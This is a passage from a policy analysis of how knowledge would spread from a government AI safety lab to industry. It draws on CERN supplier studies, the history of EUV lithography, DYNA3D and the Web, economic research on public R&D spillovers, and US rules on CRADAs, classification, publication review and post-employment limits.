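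That is far larger than 9 per cent, probably in part because of the matching. In the simplest version of the estimate, a was 0.88, which means suppliers were already patenting at 2.4 times the rate of the matched companies before their first order. The suppliers evidently differed in ways that age, size and industry didn't capture, and Bastianin and colleagues had no measure of how inventive each company already was. The researchers were also contributing to a CERN study of a future collider at the time. There is good evidence that suppliers learn something, but much weaker evidence of how much.

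For suppliers, close contact with a lab appears to matter more than money. In *Big science, learning, and innovation*, Florio, Giffoni and colleagues surveyed 669 CERN suppliers in 2017 and found that companies gained much more when they worked through problems jointly with CERN's staff than when they only delivered an order. The gain also depended on a company's ability to absorb and use new knowledge, and some of it reached the suppliers' own subcontractors. Bastianin and colleagues found an effect even among companies with small orders, mainly small and medium-sized firms doing technically demanding work.

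They also report that CERN keeps the intellectual property from its contracts, unlike the Department of Energy. CERN's suppliers went on to invent things anyway, so a safety lab that owned every patent would still teach its suppliers something.

The delay of three to seven years would be a long time in AI. If it applied to a lab that signed its first contracts in 2027, the results would appear between 2030 and 2034. But a large chip maker would probably need less time. Many of CERN's suppliers were building their first research effort, while Nvidia already has thousands of engineers who could use a good idea right away.

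### Government laboratories now borrow from AI companies

Suppliers learn from a customer in this way only if the customer knows something they don't. CERN's physicists knew more about superconducting magnets than almost anyone, and Livermore's staff knew more about running very large computers. In AI, government laboratories now often learn from their suppliers instead.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes how the Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories jointly trained a prototype language model in 2025 on data that they couldn't easily share. They used federated learning, in which each laboratory trained a copy of the model on its own data and sent only the weights to the others. Software averaged the three sets of weights, each laboratory continued training from the average, and the process repeated. The laboratories had to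 sign an agreement before they could share even the weights.

Nvidia developed NVFlare, the software that coordinated the exchange, and Meta developed Torchtitan, which trained the model at each site. Both are open source. The laboratories could therefore concentrate on preparing their data and agreeing on security rules.

Researchers at Sandia and Livermore did produce one result that could be useful to AMD and to companies considering its chips. They showed that Torchtitan runs well across many AMD chips, including on El Capitan, as well as on Nvidia's. Public money had already helped AMD design the chips in El Capitan, so the government helped create an alternative to Nvidia and then test it with commercial software.

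Glenn Lockwood, who worked on government supercomputers before moving into AI infrastructure, wrote in October 2024 that the US government's ability to run large, reliable systems was "far behind the capabilities of commercial AI supercomputers". His article, *A critique of the call for public AI*, was a reply to a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator proposal that the government should build its own AI, from chips to applications. He wanted to see a government laboratory with one of the ten fastest machines train a model with a trillion weights to completion. Laboratories had only trained such models for a few steps and written a paper about it.

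Engineers can measure in minutes how much faster a job runs on twice as many chips, but they have to run a cluster for weeks to learn whether it can keep working through the failures described above. The Torchtitan result on El Capitan was a scaling result, so it doesn't answer Lockwood's point.

Apertus is a partial answer to him, because the Swiss team completed a long training run on a public supercomputer. But it used 4,096 chips, a small cluster by commercial standards, and by the estimate above a cluster that size would have a failure only about every 11 hours.

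Lockwood also thinks engineers with these skills will keep leaving government until it offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a better working culture, and he points out that a budget dispute in Congress can leave an expensive data centre idle. He considers it unrealistic for government to build its own frontier models, even for safety research, and would rather it worked with the companies. He worked in the industry he was defending, and a lab with tens of billions of dollars could hire some of the people he has in mind. But Kothe, who spent those years on the government's side, also says that his project missed its chance in AI software. Lockwood is almost certainly right that the companies know more about running very large training jobs.

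### Would a standard cluster teach suppliers anything?

If companies know more than a government lab, the lab would mostly learn from them in its first years. Whether it could later teach its suppliers anything would depend on what it bought. CERN graded its orders on a five-point scale, and the table adds a rough guess at what an AI lab might buy at each level.

| Class | CERN's orders | An AI lab's equivalent |
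|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off the shelf, simple technology | Racks and ordinary cabling |
| 2 | Off the shelf, average technology | Time on a cloud company's existing cluster |
| 3 | Mostly off the shelf, but advanced and carefully specified | A standard cluster of the latest chips |
| 4 | Advanced and customised | A cluster with unusual storage or security |
| 5 | At the frontier, designed jointly with CERN staff | A new chip or network designed with its maker |

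A lab that rented time on an existing cluster would teach a large cloud company very little. The company would already have commercial customers running bigger jobs and reporting the same faults. CERN's off-the-shelf purchases also mostly had no measurable effect on the sellers. Buying a standard cluster is a less clear case, because Bastianin and colleagues count class 3 as high technology. But the effect they found came mainly from small and medium-sized suppliers, and Nvidia would learn little from installing one more system of a kind it sells widely.

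A small supplier might gain a lot even from a rental contract. Suppose the lab rented 20,000 chips from a young European cloud company that had never run a job on more than 2,000. The lab's engineers would find the weak cables, the storage that slows down when every machine saves at once, and the faults that appear only after a week of running. The company would fix them and could then offer a better service to commercial AI developers. This would mainly help European developers who trail the leading companies, which already have working clusters.

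Suppliers of any size could learn more if the lab's research posed problems that commercial customers don't have. Interpretability researchers, for example, often record a model's internal values as it processes text. A model with 80 layers and 5,000 values per layer produces 400,000 values for each token, or about 800 kilobytes at two bytes each. Recording them for a billion tokens, a tiny amount by training standards, would fill 800 terabytes. A lab that did this every day would need storage that could write data extremely fast, and its supplier could sell the same system to AI companies, which would use it to save their training runs more quickly.

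## What national laboratories have passed to industry

National laboratories have been passing technology to companies since the 1940s, and their record gives some idea of how often this works and how long it takes. Participants and historians have described three transfers especially well. Research on laser fusion led to a method of printing computer chips, research on a nuclear bomb led to a program that simulates car crashes, and research on particle physics led to the World Wide Web. The governments that paid for this research were not trying to help the industries that ended up with the technology.

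### Printing chips with extreme ultraviolet light

Chipmakers print circuits with light. A machine shines light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and repeats this dozens of times to build up a chip. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer circuits. In 1984 the industry was using light of 436 nanometres, according to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history that the Dutch machine maker ASML published on its website. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, but air and glass absorb it, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with almost flawless mirrors. It makes the light by firing lasers at 50,000 droplets of tin a second.

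Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented his first extreme ultraviolet lithography images in 1986, and his audience didn't believe him. Researchers in the laser fusion programme at Lawrence Livermore took up his work and proposed a complete system in 1988, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024). *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998), a briefing for Congress, traces the technology to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme, but Kinoshita's images came first.

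The Livermore proposal was also nearly abandoned. Livermore's Andrew Hawryluk recalled that a visiting professor asked in December 1987 whether the team could do anything useful with its research. Hawryluk wrote a 30-page paper on chip printing over the Christmas break. When he presented the idea at a conference, the audience was so hostile that he vowed never to mention it again. A week later Bill Brinkman of Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, called him, and Brinkman then persuaded the Department of Energy to fund the work. Intel also took an early interest, and its chief executive, Andy Grove, approved $200 million for in-house EUV research in 1992.

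In the mid-1990s the department's budget shrank, and it stopped funding the research just as the work was getting expensive. Intel paid to keep the researchers together for a while, then led a group of chipmakers called EUV LLC. In March 1997 the group signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between federal laboratories and companies, with the Livermore, Sandia and Berkeley laboratories. The companies promised $250 million over three years and covered the whole cost of the laboratories' EUV work. In return they got access to more than 100 laboratory researchers and the rights to the project's inventions, while the government kept the right to use the technology for defence without paying royalties.

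Sandia National Laboratories' *Decades of innovation* puts industry's funding at $300 million. The difference may be because the programme ran for six years instead of three, as Gwyn and Wurm (2008) record in *EUV LLC*. Chuck Gwyn, a former Sandia researcher, carried some of the knowledge to industry himself. Semiconductor Digest reported at the time that he was running the consortium from an office at Intel.

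Schacht and McLoughlin report that Nikon, a Japanese company with half of the world market for lithography machines, was then negotiating for a licence. Critics feared that it would use technology funded by American taxpayers to drive the American makers out of business, which together had less than 10 per cent of the market. The government kept Japanese suppliers out, so the consortium turned to ASML. The Dutch company joined in 1999 after promising to build a factory in the United States, to buy 55 per cent of the parts for its EUV machines from American suppliers, and to share its EUV research. Two years later it bought the last American maker of lithography machines. Today ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, although the 1997 agreement required participants to use the technology in support of American manufacturing.

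Intel and its partners hoped that factories would be using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography early in the 2000s. Their consortium built a prototype and closed in 2004. ASML shipped its own prototypes in 2006 and a production machine in 2013, and the first phones with EUV-printed chips went on sale in 2019. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme, had predicted volume production in 2006 and later admitted he was off by 13 years.

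ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research and development over 17 years. In 2012 it was so short of cash that Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in return for shares. The consortium's $250 million is roughly 4 per cent of what ASML says it spent. That money paid for an early and risky part of the work, when many people thought EUV would fail, so it probably mattered more than its small share of the spending would imply.

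All the most advanced AI chips now depend on EUV. In that sense American national laboratories did speed up AI, 31 years after the Livermore proposal and 22 years after the contract with Intel. It is harder to say by how much, because Japan and Europe had their own EUV programmes, and Kinoshita would have continued whatever Livermore did. Chipmakers also got more out of the older deep ultraviolet machines than the industry's roadmap had forecast. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre-generation chip takes nine printing steps with EUV and 34 without it. Without the laboratories, similar chips would probably still have been made, but for some years they would have cost more and had more defects.

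### The methods that lost

VerWey reports that SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, convened a task force in 1997 to compare the candidates for the next generation of lithography machines. The task force ranked EUV fourth, behind X-rays, electron beams and ion beams.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supported several of these methods through its advanced lithography programme. When it ended the programme in 2005, it estimated that it had spent $1 billion over 14 years. IBM and NTT gave up on X-ray printing because they couldn't solve problems with the masks, and Canon dropped it in 2001. Electron-beam projection, developed at Bell Labs, was too slow for a factory. ASML closed its joint venture on the method in 2001, and Nikon gave up in 2005. None of the three methods that the task force had ranked above EUV took over chip production.

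DARPA had a seat on the advisory group for the laboratories' EUV programme, and some of what it paid for must have helped EUV. But it spent a billion dollars, four times what the chipmakers promised the laboratories in 1997, and the part that went to the losing methods produced little that a chip factory could use. Those methods had large and willing industrial backers, so the conditions for transfer were about as good as they get.

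EUV looked like a failure for a long time. In 2005 a conference speaker predicted that "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." Anyone listing the national laboratories' successes and failures that year would have counted EUV as a failure, and some of the projects that look like failures today may also turn out to be successes.

### From a bomb to a crash test

Livermore's other famous transfer cost far less. In the mid-1970s the laboratory was designing a nuclear bomb that an aircraft could drop from low altitude, and needed to know what would happen when the bomb hit the ground at about 40 metres a second. No available software could simulate such an impact in three dimensions, so an engineer called John Hallquist wrote DYNA3D. The program divides an object into many small pieces, called elements, and calculates in very short time steps how each one pushes on its neighbours.

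*The History of LS-DYNA* (Benson, 2007) is a first-hand account. Hallquist developed the code alone until David Benson joined him in 1984. Hallquist had a manual ready for the public in 1976, and the government cancelled the bomb the code was written for. When someone in France asked for the code, the laboratory put it in the public domain in 1978 without restrictions. A version for the Cray-1 supercomputer followed in 1979 and ran about ten times as fast as on an older machine. Commercial programs of the time used different methods and could not use the new hardware this way.

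In the early 1980s DYNA3D attracted companies in Japan and Europe, including Rolls-Royce's jet engine business. Several companies asked the laboratory for permission to sell versions of the code. They didn't legally need it, but a laboratory lawyer always wrote a letter granting it, and two firms went on to sell versions. In 1986 engineers ran the first model of a whole car, with 3,439 elements. To simulate a crash properly, a program has to handle sheet metal that crumples and touches itself, and Benson says DYNA3D was the first program of its kind to do so.

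Car makers had a clear financial reason to want crash simulation. Ford crashed 150 Mondeo prototypes over five years at about $250,000 each, according to 1999 figures cited by Benson. Replacing 30 per cent of them with simulation would save Ford about $2.5 million a year on that model.

By 1988 Livermore had sent out about 600 tapes of its simulation programs, and Hallquist had advised about 60 companies and organisations on using DYNA3D. The Department of Energy encouraged its staff to consult in this way, but it later dropped the policy, and Hallquist's own department became slower to approve the work. He left to start the Livermore Software Technology Corporation (LSTC), which sold an improved version called LS-DYNA. Benson dates his departure to the beginning of 1989, while *John O. Hallquist*, a short biography from Michigan Tech, gives 1987. After he left, the laboratory stopped releasing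 new versions to the public.

The old code was free, and several hundred companies already used it. Many of them still became customers of the man who had written it, presumably because they needed help and he knew the program better than anyone. The free tapes had created a demand that he could meet after leaving the laboratory.

Ansys, a large maker of engineering software, bought LSTC in 2019 for about $777.8 million. That price mostly reflects thirty years of private work, during which crash models grew from a few thousand elements to over a million by 2005 and LSTC added much else. The public cost was tiny by comparison. The laboratory never had more than two main developers on the project, and Benson describes their funding as small but guaranteed. He also praises their freedom to abandon ideas that didn't work, since they had no milestones to meet. Benson has consulted for LSTC since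 leaving Livermore, so he is not neutral.

DYNA3D also relied heavily on university research, including work by two professors, Belytschko and Hughes, who Benson says made huge advances in the method. The laboratory combined university ideas with early access to supercomputers and a demanding user, the weapons programme. A government safety lab would have a similar mix.

### The Web and Mosaic

Tim Berners-Lee proposed what became the World Wide Web at CERN in March 1989, to help scientists in different countries share information. By Christmas 1990 he had written the first browser and the first server. According to CERN's *Web History*, he announced the software on public discussion groups in August 1991, and CERN put it in the public domain on 30 April 1993. By late 1993 there were more than 500 web servers, and by the end of 1994 there were 10,000, of which 2,000 were commercial.

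The software that made the Web popular came from a different public institution, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. The US National Science Foundation paid for undergraduates to work in the center's software group. Brandt (2000), a programme manager at the foundation, puts this funding at typically no more than $40,000 to $60,000 a year in *NSF's place in the history of the Web and Digital Government*. The group came across Berners-Lee's work in 1992 and started on its own browser, Mosaic. It released Mosaic for Unix computers in early 1993 and for Windows and the Macintosh later that year.

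Mosaic could show pictures and was easy to install. It was so popular that the group couldn't keep up with requests and asked the foundation for $1 million a year for three years. Reviewers liked the proposal, but nearly all of the programme's budget of over $40 million went to supercomputers. Brandt and two colleagues from another agency raised the money around the government in pieces of $100,000, eventually collecting more than $3 million, about a quarter of it from the foundation.

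By then companies were already taking over. Marc Andreessen, an undergraduate who had become the group's leading figure, founded Netscape with the entrepreneur Jim Clark and hired many of the Mosaic team. Brandt calls this "an especially high-bandwidth form of tech transfer." Spyglass, a small Illinois company that former NCSA developers had helped to found, took a licence to Mosaic in May 1994 and acquired all future commercial licensing rights that August. In a press release, *University of Illinois Assigns All Future Commercial Licensing Rights for NCSA Mosaic*, Spyglass claimed to have already licensed more than 5 million copies to other businesses. It later licensed the code to Microsoft, which used it for Internet Explorer. Volunteers turned NCSA's server software into Apache, which was the most widely used web server by 2000.

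Mosaic reached commercial products in little more than a year. It spread lawfully through free copies, a licence, a team that left, and open-source code.

Mosaic, the Illinois group's browser, had competitors. By late 1992 Tony Johnson at the Stanford accelerator laboratory, Pei Wei at the publisher O'Reilly and some students in Helsinki were all working on graphical browsers. If the Illinois group had not existed, one of these would probably have become popular within a year or two. The Web itself would have been harder to replace, because CERN gave it away. Commercial online services already existed, and without CERN one of them might have dominated for longer.

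### What economists have measured

Stories like these are poor evidence of how much public research helps industry on average, because people tend to write histories of the projects that worked. Economists have tried to correct for this by studying whole programmes, including the forgotten projects.

In *Reinventing Public R&D*, Adam Jaffe and Josh Lerner (2001) studied the laboratories that contractors run for the Department of Energy. In the 1980s Congress made it easier for these laboratories to patent and license inventions. They had been patenting much less per research dollar than universities, but caught up over the following years. Later inventors cited the laboratories' new patents at least as often as the old ones, so the laboratories do not seem to have caught up by filing weaker applications.

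This is good evidence that rules and incentives change how much a laboratory passes to industry, but weaker evidence of what companies did with the inventions, because many patents never lead to a product. A government AI lab would probably file few patents and instead influence industry through papers, code and people.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, found a cleverer way to separate the effect of money from the promise of the research. The institutes that make up the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research in the United States, mostly specialise by disease, while the panels that score grant applications specialise by scientific field. Each institute funds applications in order of rank until its money runs out. Because the institutes and panels divide research differently, one area sometimes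 gets more money than another that looked equally good.

Azoulay and colleagues compared the lucky areas with the unlucky ones and found that an extra $10 million of public funding led to 2.3 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. About half of those patents concerned a different disease from the one funded. This matters for a safety lab because it suggests that a funder's intentions are a poor guide to where the research will be used.

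The number doesn't apply to a government AI lab, because the grants went to many separate research teams. Drug companies also patent nearly everything they expect to sell, while AI companies mostly rely on secrecy, so a similar study of AI would miss most of what the companies had learned.

In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied the contracts that the Office of Scientific Research and Development gave companies and universities during the Second World War for work on radar, electronics and other urgent problems. Places that had received a lot of this work in a technology were still patenting more in it in the 1970s than places that had received little, and they had more high-technology jobs and new firms. The contracts seem to have started local clusters, which then grew because engineers and companies wanted to be near each other.

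That supports the idea that a large public project can have effects for decades, although some of its inventions stayed secret until the war was over. But the wartime office paid for work inside companies, and a lab with its own staff and buildings might do less for its neighbours, at least until people began to leave. The study measures where and in which fields innovation happened, so it cannot show when any one technology would have arrived without the war.

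Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley's *Moonshot* (2025) studies the space race, which is closer to what advocates of a big AI project have in mind. Some counties would have grown faster than others anyway, so Kantor and Whalley needed something that pushed money towards certain counties for reasons unrelated to their expected growth. They used declassified intelligence on Soviet space technology to identify counties whose inventors had already worked on similar technology. Those counties were well placed to win NASA contracts when the government responded to the Soviet programme.

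Manufacturing in space-related industries grew faster in those counties, but the gain was about the same as economists find for other kinds of government spending. If NASA's contractors had been passing much new knowledge to other companies, research money should have produced noticeably larger gains than money for roads or uniforms. So the space race is a reason not to assume that a large and ambitious programme must have large spillovers. It may still have had spillovers that the data didn't capture, because engineers can take their skills to another industry much later.

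Arnaud Dyèvre (2024) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth*. He linked decades of American patents to the companies that owned them and measured how close each company's technology was to research funded by the government or by other companies. Public research raised the productivity of companies with similar technology two to three times as much as private research did, and smaller companies gained the most. Dyèvre estimates that the decline in American public research explains about a third of the long slowdown in productivity growth.

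Dyèvre finds that government-funded inventions draw more on science, which may make them useful to more people. A safety lab that studied how models work would resemble that kind of research more than one that tuned chatbots would. The finding about small companies is also consistent with what happened after DeepSeek published its reasoning model, when companies and university groups that trailed the leaders made the most visible use of it. But Dyèvre's result concerns the effect of public research in general on productivity, not how soon an AI capability arrives.

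Kantor and Whalley's finding of a modest effect and Dyèvre's finding of a large one don't necessarily conflict. The space programme that Kantor and Whalley studied bought specific hardware in a hurry, while the public research that Dyèvre studied includes a lot of work closer to basic science.

All of these studies also report averages, which can be misleading for a single lab. Suppose that of 100 public projects, 95 produce nothing for industry, four are worth $50 million each and one is worth $2 billion. The average is $22 million, but no project is worth close to that amount. A government that funds one lab gets one draw from a distribution like this. A very large lab with hundreds of research teams would be more predictable than a small one, but its teams would share leadership and chips, so they would tend to succeed or fail together.

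### How far the comparison with AI holds

The famous cases are a very selected sample. By early 1998 the Department of Energy's laboratories had signed about 3,000 cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), and the one people still cite is the agreement with Intel's consortium. Even if 30 others had mattered as much, that would be 1 per cent. The Centre for Future Generations mentions the Web in its case for a CERN for AI, but the Web is also a famous case, and most of what laboratories pass to industry may matter much less.

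People often add that transfer takes decades. The cases don't support that as a general rule.

| | Laboratory result | Early commercial use | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Livermore proposal, 1988 | Phones with EUV-printed chips, 2019 | 31 |
| DYNA3D | First manual, 1976 | Whole-car crash model, 1986 | 10 |
| The Web | First browser and server, 1990 | 2,000 commercial servers, 1994 | 4 |
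| Mosaic | First pre-release, January 1993 | Spyglass licence, May 1994 | 1.3 |

The delay before industry can use a laboratory's result seems to depend mostly on what else a company has to get first. The slowest of these results to reach industry was a machine with 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers, and the fastest was a free program that people could download and run on a computer they already had. DYNA3D was also software, but its users needed a supercomputer, and Benson says industry was only starting to buy supercomputers around 1989.

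AI companies do very well on that test. They already have the chips, the data and engineers who can read a paper and start testing its main idea the same week. They also use some of the same software as public labs, such as Nvidia's training code. Car makers in 1976 did not have this kind of absorptive capacity. A new training method needs no factory, and a company can use it in its next run. But if the lab designed a new chip with a manufacturer, the chip would have to go through the same slow stages as any other, and the lag would be years.

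Ideas also spread faster between organisations whose staff know each other. A weapons laboratory and a car maker had few reasons to talk before DYNA3D, but a government AI lab would probably hire from the same few companies it might help, and its staff would go to the same conferences and often live in the same cities. Asking a friend at another organisation whether something works can cut a year's delay to a month.

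The same closeness reduces what the lab can add. In the historical cases, public laboratories were usually ahead of industry. Livermore had software that no company could buy, and CERN had a working Web before any company was selling one. EUV is a partial exception, because Kinoshita worked for a company, but American chipmakers went to the national laboratories for much of the expertise. In AI, the companies are ahead. Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues that their research has far outpaced the public sector's, and that a CERN-like body for AI safety would depend on them for information about the most capable models.

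These two effects work against each other, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a car maker in 1976 would have needed 15 years to develop crash simulation by itself, but took ten years to adopt Livermore's version, so it gained five years. Now suppose an AI company would have had a training method working in eight months, but needs three months to test and adopt the government lab's version, so it gains five months. The AI company adopted the public result forty times as fast as the car maker did but gained far less time, because it was already close to finding the method itself. If the company had been only two months from a working method, the lab's version would have saved it no time.

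The EUV consortium also hints at what companies are willing to share. Its members were competing chipmakers, but they all needed the same machine and none planned to build it, so they lost little by pooling the research. AI companies might be just as willing to pool work on testing software or on ways to detect dangerous behaviour. They have much less reason to share training know-how with a lab that their rivals also visit.

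The lab could still get ahead of the companies on problems that they have no reason to work on. Livermore got ahead in simulating three-dimensional impacts because it had a bomb to design and no available software could simulate them. A safety lab would have unusual problems too, such as training models to misbehave in order to study them. Companies might use the solutions in ways that nobody at the lab had thought of, just as drug companies patented treatments for diseases that the grants did not target. The lab's managers couldn't screen out such by-products in advance, because they wouldn't know what to look for.

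## Rules that spread the lab's knowledge and rules that hold it back

The lab can't screen out useful by-products in advance, so the default rule for releasing results matters a lot. In most public research, results get out unless someone decides to withhold them. American federal laboratories also have a legal duty to help industry use their work. A safety lab that wanted to keep its training methods to itself would need an exemption or a good argument that the duty doesn't apply.

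### The duty to pass technology on

The duty comes from the Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act of 1980, which makes the federal government responsible for getting full use out of the research it pays for. A laboratory with 200 or more technical staff needs at least one full-time person who looks for research with commercial potential and tells companies about it. Each agency reports every year on its patents, its licences and how long companies waited for a licence. Those reports would reflect badly on a director who held everything back.

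In 1986 Congress went further and made technology transfer part of the job of every scientist and engineer in a federal laboratory. It also told laboratory directors to count this work in employees' favour in promotions and performance reviews. Both rules are still in Counsel Stack's *Utilization of Federal technology*, an online copy of the law with recent amendments.

A safety lab could refuse to share some technology, because its scientists would have to pass on technology only when doing so is consistent with the lab's mission. Executive Order 12591, which President Reagan signed in 1987 to push laboratories to share technology with industry, also lets the head of an agency hold back any technology whose transfer would harm national security. The lab could argue that speeding up AI is against its mission. But a later director, or a president who mainly wanted American companies to win,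 could decide that it fits the mission, so an exemption in the lab's founding law would protect it better.

The Bayh-Dole Act, also from 1980, lets universities, non-profit bodies and small businesses own the inventions they make with federal money. Reagan's order directed agencies to give contractors of any size the same right, provided the government could use the inventions for free. Contractors run most of the Department of Energy's laboratories, so the operator of a safety lab set up the same way could own its inventions and license them. The Act would probably spread less knowledge in AI than it has in medicine, because AI developers rely more on secrecy than on patents. Reagan's order also called for a policy that would let contractors keep the rights to software, which would matter more to an AI company than patent rights.

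### What a company gets from a joint agreement

In a CRADA, such as the 1997 deal with Intel's consortium, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it can't give the company money. Under current law, reprinted in PolicyRisk's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements*, the laboratory has to offer its partner the option of an exclusive licence, within an agreed field of use, to anything that laboratory staff invent under the agreement. The government keeps the right to use the invention and, in exceptional cases such as an unmet health or safety need, can make the company license it to others.

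The law also bars the laboratory from disclosing trade secrets that the company brings to the project. The laboratory may keep the joint results confidential for up to five years if they would have counted as trade secrets had the company supplied them. In 2021 Congress allowed up to 30 years for technologies that take longer to reach the market, such as nuclear technology.

Five years is a very long time in AI, where open-weight models trail the best closed ones by something like four to seven months. A company that developed a training method with the lab could use it for several generations of models before the lab published anything. The confidentiality keeps the method from everyone except the partner, but it does not slow progress at the frontier, since the partner could well be one of the leading companies. Laboratory directors must give small firms special consideration, but a small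 firm has less to offer a lab that needs tens of thousands of chips.

The same law lets a laboratory allow former employees to help commercialise what they invented there, if ethics rules permit. Congress wanted to make it easier for people to do what John Hallquist did when he left Livermore for his own crash-simulation company.

### CERN and the Genesis Mission

CERN has a simpler rule. Its founding convention, which European governments signed in 1953, keeps it out of military work and requires that its results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". CERN's members lose very little by this, because physics papers don't enable anyone to build a rival collider. A government AI lab with the same clause would have to make public its most valuable results, such as its scaling rules and failed runs.

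The Genesis Mission is the closest American precedent for a state AI programme with company partners. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, directing the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, train scientific models on it, and run AI agents that help with experiments. The programme aims to speed up science, and safety research is at most a small part of it.

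The order left most of the terms to the department, which had to write standard partnership agreements, including CRADAs and agreements on sharing data and models. It also had to set policies on who would own, license and commercialise the results, including inventions from experiments directed by AI. Outside partners would have to pass vetting and follow the rules on classified information and exports. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia.

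A safety lab that copied these terms would start with the leading developers as partners, and what those developers learned would depend on the wording of each agreement. The order's controls mainly guard against foreign governments and careless handling of data. They don't address the risk that an American partner learns too much about training.

### Ways to hold knowledge back

Classification is the strongest tool for holding back the lab's knowledge. Under rules President Obama set in 2009, officials can classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it and its release could be expected to damage national security. They can't classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security. A recipe for training a model that can attack computer networks would probably qualify, but a general finding about how neural networks learn probably wouldn't.

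Classification binds the people who receive the information, but it doesn't stop others from discovering it themselves. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because since 1946 American law has restricted information about how to build them, no matter who works it out. No such law covers AI, so if the lab classified a training method and Google found it independently, Google could use it.

Secret work would also make hiring harder. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes the sealed buildings American agencies use, which have armed guards, computers cut off from outside networks and areas where even fitness trackers are banned. Background checks can take months or years. By one measure, nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China, and the government might never be able to clear many of them. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus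 Center, expected that engineers who had to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead.

Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of how to protect model weights, told the magazine that the strictest measures would affect only small groups, since most staff never need to read the full weights of a frontier model. Those measures could help prevent theft, but they would do much less to stop knowledge from spreading lawfully. Companies that hire the lab's engineers want their judgement about training, and hundreds of staff without access to the full weights would have that judgement.

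Compartments deal with this more directly. Each team learns only what it needs, so an engineer who leaves knows one part of the recipe. As jhallard pointed out, expertise at AI companies is already divided between specialists, so compartments might disrupt work less than they would in other fields. But the cause of a failing run can lie in the data, the settings, the code or a faulty cable, and compartments would slow engineers down by keeping them from checking all four. To explain why a model misbehaves, safety researchers also need to know how it learned.

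A lab can also review papers before its staff publish them. American courts will enforce agreements of this kind even after people leave. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits of Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without submitting it, although the government didn't claim that the book contained secrets. Reviewers can stop publication or just delay it, and a short calculation shows when a delay is useful:

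months a company gains = months until it would have found the method − months it needs to adopt the method − months of delay

In the earlier example, an AI company gains five months (eight minus three) from the lab's training method, so a five-month delay in releasing it removes the gain. If companies have neglected a safety subject and would have taken three years to reach the lab's finding, the same delay reduces their gain from 33 months (36 minus three) to 28, and every model released in the meantime lacks the safeguard. A blanket delay therefore works well against methods that companies were about to find anyway, which would have sped them up only a little, but it also holds up neglected safety work. Reviewers would need to delay training methods and release safety findings quickly, so they would have to understand both.

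Licences are the mildest restriction. A lab can give a method to chosen companies on condition that they keep it confidential or use it only for certain purposes. But limits on use are hard to check, because a company's engineers can't forget what they have read.

### Limits on the next job

American law puts few limits on where government scientists work next. The main statute bars former officials from representing a company before the government on matters they handled, in some cases for life. It applies to contacts with the government, so an engineer could leave a federal safety lab and immediately start training models at a company.

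Procurement law is a little stricter. Officials with a leading role in a contract worth more than $10 million can't take pay from that contractor for a year afterwards. This would apply to the manager who chose the lab's chip supplier, but not to the engineers who kept the chips running. It is also a crime for federal employees to reveal company trade secrets they learned at work, and they must protect classified information for life, but neither rule restricts their use of general skills.

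Most staff at the national laboratories work for the university or company that runs the site, so the main statute on former officials largely doesn't apply to them. Their employer could ask them to sign a non-compete agreement, but whether it could be enforced would depend on state law. California, home to Livermore and Berkeley, enforces almost none of these agreements. Courts in Tennessee and New Mexico, where Oak Ridge and Los Alamos are, generally enforce reasonable ones. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a court struck down its rule before it took effect.

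Congress could write a special rule limiting where a safety lab's staff can work after they leave. In 2022 it barred people leaving certain intelligence jobs from working for foreign governments for at least 30 months. A similar ban on working for AI companies would probably deter the people the lab most needs, because many of them would come from those companies and expect to go back.

Paid leave would be a gentler option. Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing British staff on full pay for up to a year so that they couldn't join rivals straight away. A government lab that did this for six months with an engineer earning $150,000 a year would pay her $75,000, less than a day's rent on 2,000 chips at $2 an hour each. By the time she started her new job, her knowledge of particular settings and failed experiments would be partly out of date, but her judgement would still be useful.

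Rules that keep staff quiet can also keep them from reporting danger. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a formal way for technical staff to object to unsafe decisions anonymously, through a representative. She wants this to cover contractors as well as government employees. Existing protection for contractors who report wrongdoing applies to "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which is hard to prove when experts disagree about how likely the danger is. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. A sealed safety lab would need protections like these more than an open one, because outside scientists couldn't check its work.

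### How three proposals divide access

Three of the plans for a safety lab say something about who would learn what.

| | Where sensitive work happens | Who takes part | What leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation (Hammond) | Top-secret government data centres with no outside connection | Cleared staff of the leading companies | The companies' own work and a shared roadmap |
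| Ho and colleagues | Inside the project, with information kept in separate silos | Members, perhaps a restricted group | Safety findings for everyone, other inventions for member states |
| Centre for Future Generations | A central site for work in the upper security tier | Full members, with others limited to the lower tier | Open models, then licensed weights, then answers from a model the lab runs |

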